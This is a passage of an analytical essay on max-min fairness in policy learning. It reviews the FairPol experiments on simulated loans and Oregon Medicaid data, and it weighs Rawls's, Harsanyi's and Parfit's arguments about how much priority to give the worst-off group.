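Frauen and colleagues trained FairPol on 80 per cent of 3,000 simulated loan applicants, tested it on the rest, and repeated the test five times. They also calculated the unrestricted optimal policy and the best action-fair policy from the true outcome functions. The FairPol rows below use the doubly robust estimator. All values are multiplied by ten, as in the paper.

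| Policy | Value, group 0 | Value, group 1 | Policy value | Difference in treatment rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted optimum | 0.74 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 24 |
| Best action-fair policy | 0.01 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 0 |
| FairPol, action fairness only | 0.02 | 1.43 | 1.01 | 2 |
| FairPol, equal-value fairness added | 0.34 | 1.09 | 0.86 | 8 |
| FairPol, max-min fairness added | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |

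Max-min fairness works here, raising the worst-off group's value from 0.02 to 0.73, almost the highest value that any policy could give it. The losses are also large, as group 1's value halves and the policy value falls by more than a quarter.

In Frauen and colleagues' results, the max-min policy has a worst-case policy value of 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the optimal unrestricted policy. They write that the max-min policy achieves a "larger worst-case policy value compared to the optimal unrestricted policy", but that is impossible because the unrestricted optimum gives every group its best value. The max-min policy does improve on the action-fair policy.

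The policy values imply that group 1 makes up about 70 per cent of the applicants, which explains why the best action-fair policy suits group 1 perfectly and leaves group 0 with almost nothing. If the groups were equally large, this policy would have a policy value of (0.01 + 1.46)/2, or about 0.73, the same as the max-min policy, so the whole loss in policy value comes from the groups' unequal sizes.

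The test provides little evidence about blindness because one covariate is always negative in group 0 and positive in group 1. A blind policy can therefore tell the groups apart, and only the independence requirement restricts it. Comparing treatment rates doesn't fully test independence either, because the chances of treatment could have the same average in both groups but different distributions. In repeats of the experiment, the difference in treatment rates under the max-min policy was 1 to 2 percentage points instead of 0.

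The equal-value row casts doubt on the training. That version of FairPol maximises the policy value minus half the gap between the groups. Its policy scores 0.86 − 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.49, on this measure, while the max-min policy scores 0.73. The training therefore missed a much better policy, which FairPol found with a different objective.

In the main experiment, all three estimators used the true outcome functions and propensity scores, and they gave nearly the same max-min results. When Frauen and colleagues estimated these functions and scores from the data, the max-min values barely changed. With action fairness alone, however, the outcome-model version's policy value fell from 1.02 to 0.88 and varied widely between runs, while the other two versions remained stable. The max-min results were also stable with 1,000 applicants instead of 3,000. The training data still included about 240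 members of the smaller group, so the experiments do not show how FairPol performs when a group is very small.

### The Oregon Medicaid test

The second test uses data on 24,646 people from Oregon's 2008 health insurance lottery. The outcome is what a person paid out of pocket for medical care over six months, and higher values in the table mean lower costs. The figures after ± are standard deviations across five runs.

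| Policy | Men's value | Women's value | Policy value | Correlation between recommendation and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.165 ± 0.003 | 0.137 ± 0.005 | 0.129 |
| Action fairness only | 0.093 ± 0.006 | 0.160 ± 0.003 | 0.130 ± 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Equal-value fairness added | 0.093 ± 0.006 | 0.160 ± 0.003 | 0.130 ± 0.004 | 0.067 |
| Max-min fairness added | 0.100 ± 0.011 | 0.157 ± 0.008 | 0.131 ± 0.008 | 0.057 |

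Adding max-min fairness raised men's value from 0.093 to 0.100. This 0.007 gain may be chance, since men's value typically varied by 0.011 between runs of the max-min policy. There was also little room for improvement, since even the unrestricted policy gave men only 0.101.

The correlation with gender also rose, from 0.015 to 0.057. The representation probably still carried some information about gender, and the policy could raise men's value by using it. Part of the gain may therefore come from weaker action fairness rather than from a better choice among equally action-fair policies. A cleaner test would compare policies with the same correlation.

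The estimates are open to doubt. The lottery randomised the offer of insurance, but the action in this test is signing up for Medicaid, which people decided for themselves. Someone who expected large medical bills had more reason to sign up. The covariates are age, language, earlier emergency visits, the week of signing up and the number of people who signed up together. None measures income, and only the emergency visits directly indicate health. As in Bian and colleagues' tests on real data, nobody knows the true outcomes under the new policies, so training and evaluating them both rely partly on an outcome model.

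Frauen and colleagues had no other method to compare FairPol with, because they found none that handled their fairness criteria for general policies. Reweighting the groups, as in *Minimax Group Fairness*, would have been a natural comparison, at least for the second step.

### Limiting the gap instead

Guo and colleagues aim for equal-value fairness by limiting the gap between two groups' values, but their algorithm works much like reweighting. When the gap is too wide, it increases the weight on the group with the lower value and reduces the weight on the other. They point out that the reduced weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the better-off group's value down. Max-min weights are never negative, so this kind of levelling down cannot occur.

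One of their experiments shows how hard it is to control a gap with few records. The policy had to choose which of four answers correctly described when a person had last used a drug, and the data covered 1,876 people. The permitted gap between the policy's accuracy for women and for men was 0.03, but the average gap on new data was 0.046 when the records came from random choices. RobinHood, an older method that requires high confidence that the gap is within the limit, kept it to 0.018. But it chose correctly only 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

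A larger experiment used 320,120 records of messages reminding patients to collect a prescription. The policy chose among 12 sending times.

| Policy | Women's collection rate | Men's collection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Highest overall rate | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gap limited | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Limiting the gap raised men's rate by two points and lowered women's by one. This is surprising because the policy's inputs included gender. By the first lemma, an optimal policy would already have sent men messages at the best times for them, so no limit on the gap could have helped them. Unless the two-point gain is an estimation error, ordinary training had not found that optimum, perhaps because one model had to serve both groups across 1,578 covariates. In that case, extra weight on the worse-off group can correct for imperfect training, even if the groups' interests do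 not conflict.

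## Is the worst-off group's average the right thing to maximise?

People who defend max-min aims usually appeal to John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls asks what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or tastes. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, then adopt the difference principle, under which inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. For example, entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled workers only if lowering those prospects would make the workers even worse off.

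### How far Rawls's case carries over

One of Rawls's arguments relies on the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. He thinks the rule is poor in general but reasonable when the chooser can't estimate probabilities, cares little for anything above the minimum they can secure, and would find some outcomes of the other options intolerable. He argues that choosing the basic rules of a society without knowing your place in it meets all three conditions, because other principles might permit serfdom or worse.

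An employment office, by contrast, knows what share of the applicants are women and can estimate how the course affects them. People above the minimum still benefit from an extra month in work, and being placed on the wrong course is far less harmful than serfdom. This argument therefore gives little support to max-min fairness in policy learning.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the criterion of fairness and the rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and defends the first without relying on the second. The book also contains an argument that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they were born into. If society counts further gains to the more fortunate as valuable for their own sake, they benefit twice, first from luck and then from society's institutions. This argument carries over better, since nobody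 earns their gender either, but it assumes that the group with the higher value is the more fortunate one.

Rawls compares the expectations of representative people, such as a typical unskilled worker. He measures these expectations by primary goods, things people want whatever their plans, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. He applies the difference principle to the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions taken together. On this view, if free trade ruins an industry, its workers have no complaint of injustice as long as free trade is best for the least advantaged overall. Similarly, a training programme that does little for women might be part of a set of institutions that serves them well.

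Rawls uses a separate term, allocative justice, for dividing a given stock of goods among particular people with known needs. If those people did not produce the goods together and have no prior claims on them, he finds it natural to share by need, or even to maximise total satisfaction. An office allocating a fixed number of course places looks more like this case than like the founding of a society.

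Looking at one decision at a time can also identify the wrong group as worst off. Women on average live longer than men but earn less, so a hospital that maximised the lower life expectancy would favour men, while an employment office that maximised the lower earnings would favour women. Neither would have considered which group was worse off in life as a whole.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi imagined choosing a society without knowing your place in it before Rawls did, and drew the opposite conclusion. Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that a rational person would assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility by choosing the society with the highest average utility. If Y measures utility, that average is the policy value V(π), so this is a moral argument for ordinary policy learning.

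Harsanyi complains that people who follow maximin act as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to end up in the worst position. When maximin is applied to groups, this is sometimes an exaggeration. The adversary's weights are the probabilities of belonging to each group that would justify a max-min policy. In the student-loan example, where women are a fifth of the applicants, the max-min policy is among the best for someone who puts the chance of being a woman at one third. But in the employment office with one rule for everybody, the adversary puts all the weight on women, so the complaint is accurate.

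Harsanyi's moral objection to the difference principle is that it puts the worst-off person's interests above everyone else's, however little that person gains. In his best-known case, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only some months longer. Harsanyi thinks that under the difference principle the cancer patient should get the drug, as the less fortunate of the two, but that by common sense the other patient should.

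He gives no figures, so suppose the drug adds 40 years of life for the healthy patient and three months for the cancer patient. If the outcome is remaining life, max-min doesn't settle this case, because whoever goes without the drug dies at once and the lowest value is zero either way. Leximin would even treat the healthy patient. But the objection becomes stronger for groups. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients of each kind and 1,000 doses, and gives a share p of the doses to the otherwise healthy. The group values, in years, are

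otherwise healthy: 40p

cancer: 0.25(1 − p)

Max-min fairness makes the two groups' average gains equal, at p = 0.0062. About six doses go to the otherwise healthy patients and 994 to those with cancer, and patients in each group gain an average of three months. This adds about 500 years of life in total, while giving every dose to the otherwise healthy patients would add 40,000.

Rawls anticipated a version of this objection, in which a billion dollars for the better-off depends on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that real societies don't face such choices. With equal liberties, open careers and a competitive economy, the better-off gain mostly in ways that also help the worst-off, and large disparities tend to shrink. In the 1974 paper, as Harsanyi quotes it, Rawls adds that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", not meant to guide how a doctor treats patients.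 Harsanyi answers that his cases have nothing to do with scale, because a whole country must also decide whether its scarce medical staff should first treat those who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill.

Harsanyi seems right about scale, as the hospital's figures show, though this may not defeat Rawls's theory of the basic structure. Neither of Rawls's replies helps defend max-min fairness for a single policy. No economic mechanism ensures that an antibiotic for one patient also helps another, so a policymaker can face the choices that Rawls considers unrealistic. If his principle applies only to the basic structure, an office that uses it to allocate course places needs some other argument.

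Harsanyi accepts maximin as a rough guide in areas such as income tax, because it requires less detailed comparison of different people's utilities. To apply it, you need to know who is worst off and what would help them, but not how much a gain to one person is worth compared with a loss to another. This is an advantage where outcomes are hard to compare.

### Equality and priority

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two reasons for favouring the worse-off. Egalitarians think it is bad that some people are worse off than others. On what Parfit calls the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, whatever anyone else has. He compares this to altitude, since people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The Priority View avoids the levelling-down objection because, on this view, narrowing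 a gap is in no way good if it helps nobody.

Max-min fairness is closer to giving priority to the worse-off than to valuing equality, because it attaches no value to closing a gap. But it is more extreme than the Priority View, which allows a large enough benefit to the better-off to outweigh a smaller one to the worse-off. Parfit compares a world where everyone is at 150 with one where half the people are at N and half at 200. He expects people who value both equality and total benefit to find the choice hard for some values of N, perhaps from 120 to 150. Under max-min, having everyone at 150 is better even if N is 149, although in the other world half the people would have 50 more and the rest only 1 less.

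Max-min fairness also differs from the Priority View in that the importance of a benefit depends on other groups' levels as well as the recipient's own. Suppose women average 10 months in work and men 12, so the office values any increase in the women's average. If a third group is added that averages 9 months whatever the office does, the lowest average is 9 under every policy, and helping women no longer counts, although their situation has not changed. Leximin would still count gains for women in this case, but only because nothing can be done for the third group. If the office could raise that group's average by a single day, leximin would rank that increase above any gain for women.

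### People within the group

Under max-min fairness, other groups' gains cannot compensate for a loss to the worst-off group, however large those gains are. Within the worst-off group, though, max-min fairness adds up gains and losses as ordinary policy learning does, so the group's average can rise while its worst-off members lose.

Suppose half the women who apply to the employment office care for a relative, and the office doesn't record this. The course keeps these women from the few jobs that fit their hours, but it helps the other women a great deal and makes no difference to men.

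| Applicants | Months in work without the course | Months in work with the course |
|---|---|---|
| Women who care for a relative | 4 | 2 |
| Other women | 12 | 18 |
| All women | 8 | 10 |
| Men | 14 | 14 |

The max-min policy gives every woman a place. This raises the lowest group value from 8 to 10 but halves the time in work of the people who had least to begin with. If the office recorded caring duties, it could give places only to women without them, and the women's average would rise to 11. But even with perfect records, a shortage of places or a ban on using some characteristic could bring the conflict back.

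Whether this is a defect depends on the reason for comparing groups. If the concern is that employers and public offices disadvantage women because they are women, a higher average for women is at least relevant evidence that the disadvantage has shrunk. The average for women is the wrong measure if the concern is instead about people who can hardly find work at all.

Harm can also go unseen among people with identical records. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) discusses a much-debated example in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men, so the gain in group value is the same for both. The treatment saves 28 per cent of the women and harms none. It saves 49 per cent of the men but kills another 21 per cent who would otherwise have lived. If there isn't enough treatment for everyone, Scauda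 and colleagues would treat women first.

Researchers can seldom tell from data how many people a treatment harms, but they can calculate an upper limit. Scauda and colleagues rank possible changes of treatment by the expected gain divided by the greatest harm consistent with the data. In one group in their example, a change of treatment raises the success rate from 15 to 65 per cent. The change can harm at most 15 per cent of the group, since only 15 per cent would have done well on the old treatment. In another group, the success rate rises from 55 to 95 per cent, and the change can harm at most 5 per cent, since only 5 per cent do badly on the new treatment. The first change brings the larger gain, but the second ranks higher, with a score of 8 against 3.3.

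So caution about harm means prioritising the group that was doing better, rather than the worse-off group as max-min fairness would. Someone who cares about both avoiding harm and helping the worst-off has to decide which matters more.

### How to draw the groups

Suppose the office must hire one of two training providers for all applicants. Women under 40, women over 40, men under 40 and men over 40 each make up a quarter of the applicants.

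| Months in work | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 12 | 6 |
| Women over 40 | 4 | 8 |
| Men under 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Men over 40 | 10 | 12 |
| Lowest average, by gender | 8 (women) | 7 (women) |
| Lowest average, by age | 7 (over 40) | 8 (under 40) |
| Lowest average, by gender and age | 4 (women over 40) | 6 (women under 40) |

The average over all applicants is 9 months with either provider. Under max-min fairness, the office chooses the first provider if it compares women with men, and the second if it compares younger with older applicants or compares all four groups.

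Dividing groups further can lower the lowest group average but never raise it, because a group's average can't be below the averages of all its parts. Max-min fairness is the same as ordinary policy learning when the whole population is one group. When every combination of characteristics is its own group, the aim is to help whichever kind of person has the lowest expected outcome. The more finely the office divides people, the further it moves from average welfare towards the original egalitarian rule, and no fact about the policy's effects determines where it should stop.

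Rawls admits "a certain arbitrariness" in identifying the least advantaged. He suggests counting either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. He uses broad positions because a theory that gave separate weight to wheat farmers and dairy farmers would face endless competing claims. He also wants positions that people start life in rather than choose.

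Sex and race meet that last condition. Rawls treats them as relevant positions when people's basic rights depend on them. In that case, he holds, an inequality that favours men is just only if it benefits women and is acceptable from their standpoint. But he expects economic position to be enough in a just society. An office that groups people by gender is in effect judging that its society is not yet just in that respect. That may well be true, but the office would still have to explain why it ignores income.

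### Level, gain and shortfall

Even after the groups are fixed, "worst off" can mean several things. Max-min fairness compares the groups' expected values. A policymaker could instead compare how much each group gains from the policy, or how far each falls short of the best value it could have.

Take two equally large groups, A and B, and a course with places for half of all applicants. Without the course, A averages 4 months in work and B averages 10. A place adds 4 months for members of A and 12 for members of B. If the office places a share a of group A and fills the remaining places from group B, the group values are

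A: 4 + 4a

B: 10 + 12(1 − a)

The best that A can have is 8 months, and the best that B can have is 22.

| Aim | Share of A placed | A's value | B's value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the lowest level | 100% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Raise the smallest gain | 75% | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Reduce the largest shortfall | 25% | 5 | 19 | 12 |
| Raise the average | 0% | 4 | 22 | 13 |

Group A stays behind whatever the office does, so the first aim gives A every place. The gains are equal when 4a = 12(1 − a), so three-quarters of A get places and both groups gain 3 months. The shortfalls are equal when 4(1 − a) = 12a, so a quarter of A get places and both groups are 3 months below their best. Han and colleagues favour a rule based on the share of the possible improvement, which would give places to half of each group.

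Decision theorists make a similar distinction for choices without probabilities. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists maximin and minimax regret as separate rules. Regret is the gap between the best attainable welfare and the welfare the chosen option brings, and Opocher describes it as the usual loss in econometric work on policy choice. In that work, the worst case is an unfavourable state of the world, such as an effect the researcher misjudged. Applying minimax regret to groups instead of states gives the shortfall rule.

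Rawls clearly means levels, since how well off people were at the start plays no essential role in his principle. Using gains makes sense on the narrower view that an office should share out the benefits of its own programme fairly and leave older inequalities to others. In the example, using gains keeps B 6 months ahead, as it was without the course.

Shortfalls are the hardest to defend as a measure of who is worst off. They favour the group that the course helps most, which here was already ahead. A destitute group that the course can't help has no shortfall. And if employers refuse to hire women who have taken the course, this discrimination lowers the women's best attainable value and so makes their shortfall small. The case for using shortfalls is that they exclude differences in level that no available policy could remove.

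### What the alternatives give up

Viviano and Bradic's rule, which picks the fairest of the Pareto-optimal policies, avoids the waste that ties allow under max-min fairness. But in the course example, every way of filling all the places is Pareto-optimal, so the choice depends on how the office measures fairness. Minimising the difference in levels gives every place to A, minimising the difference in gains gives places to three-quarters of A, and equalising treatment rates gives places to half of A.

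The rule also doesn't guarantee that the lowest group value is as high as possible. Suppose one policy gives three groups values of 5, 6 and 14, and another gives them 4, 7 and 8. Neither policy is better for every group. If we measure fairness by how small the gap is between the highest and lowest values, the rule selects the second policy, even though its lowest value is 4 instead of 5.

The α-expected welfare that Fan, Qi and Xu maximise is the average outcome among the worst-off fraction α of individuals:

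(1/α) ∫₀^α q_π(u) du

where q_π(u) is the outcome at position u when people are lined up from worst to best under the policy π, so that q_π(0.1) is the outcome a tenth of the way up. With α = 1 this is the policy value, and as α shrinks it approaches the outcome of the worst-off person.

If everyone in a given row of the carers example has the outcome shown there, the course lowers the average of the worst-off quarter (α = ¼) from 4 months to 2, so the office would not place women on it. The office would make the same choice for any α below one half, but would place women on the course for any α above three-quarters. Keeping women off the course protects the carers, but every other woman then spends 6 fewer months in work.

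This approach gives no special weight to groups. If women were consistently behind men but few of them were in the lowest tenth, an office using α = 0.1 would have little reason to help them. The approach also can't detect the harm from the treatment that kills some men and saves more, because it depends only on the final distribution of outcomes. If one person moves from the middle to the bottom and another moves the other way, that distribution may stay the same.

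A welfare function can instead give extra but limited weight to the worse-off, as the Priority View suggests. One standard form maximises

Σ P(S = s) V_s(π)^(1−ε) / (1 − ε)

with the logarithm of V_s(π) in place of the fraction when ε = 1. A small gain to a group at level v then counts in proportion to 1/v^ε. With ε = 0 this is ordinary policy learning, and as ε grows it approaches max-min fairness.

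In the course example, the office gives every place to group B if ε is below about 0.6. It places 42 per cent of group A when ε = 1 and 80 per cent when ε = 2. If ε is above about 4.9, it gives every place to group A, as max-min fairness does. In the hospital example, if the outcome is length of life and every patient is assumed to be 40 years old, the same formula gives every dose of the antibiotic to the otherwise healthy patients for any ε below about 7.3.

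With ε = 5, the same formula gives the max-min answer for the course and Harsanyi's answer for the antibiotic. This makes a large but limited weight easier to defend than absolute priority, at least for single decisions. But someone must choose ε, and Parfit concedes that under the Priority View only judgement can decide how much priority to give. Rawls thinks that a sufficiently cautious version of average utility could come so close to the difference principle that the simplicity of his principle would decide between them. The two may be that close for the course, but they clearly differ on the antibiotic.

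The formula still averages within groups, so at any ε the office would approve the course that harms carers. To protect individuals, the office can transform each person's outcome before averaging, then maximise that average. With logarithms, the carers' fall from 4 months to 2 counts for more than the other women's rise from 12 to 18, so the office rejects the course. This is ordinary policy learning with a different Y, so the first lemma applies and existing methods work without change.

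But transforming individual outcomes raises a problem about risk. McCarthy, who defends the idea behind the Priority View but rejects the view itself, points out that early discussions mostly ignored risk. Suppose someone would certainly spend 11 months in work without a course, and either 4 or 20 months with it, at equal odds. The course raises the expected number of months to 12. But the average logarithm of the two possible outcomes equals the logarithm of about 9 months, so the office would refuse a place even if this person were the only applicant and cared only about the expected number of months. If the office instead transformed each person's expected outcome, it would approve the course but give no extra weight to people who turn out to be unlucky.
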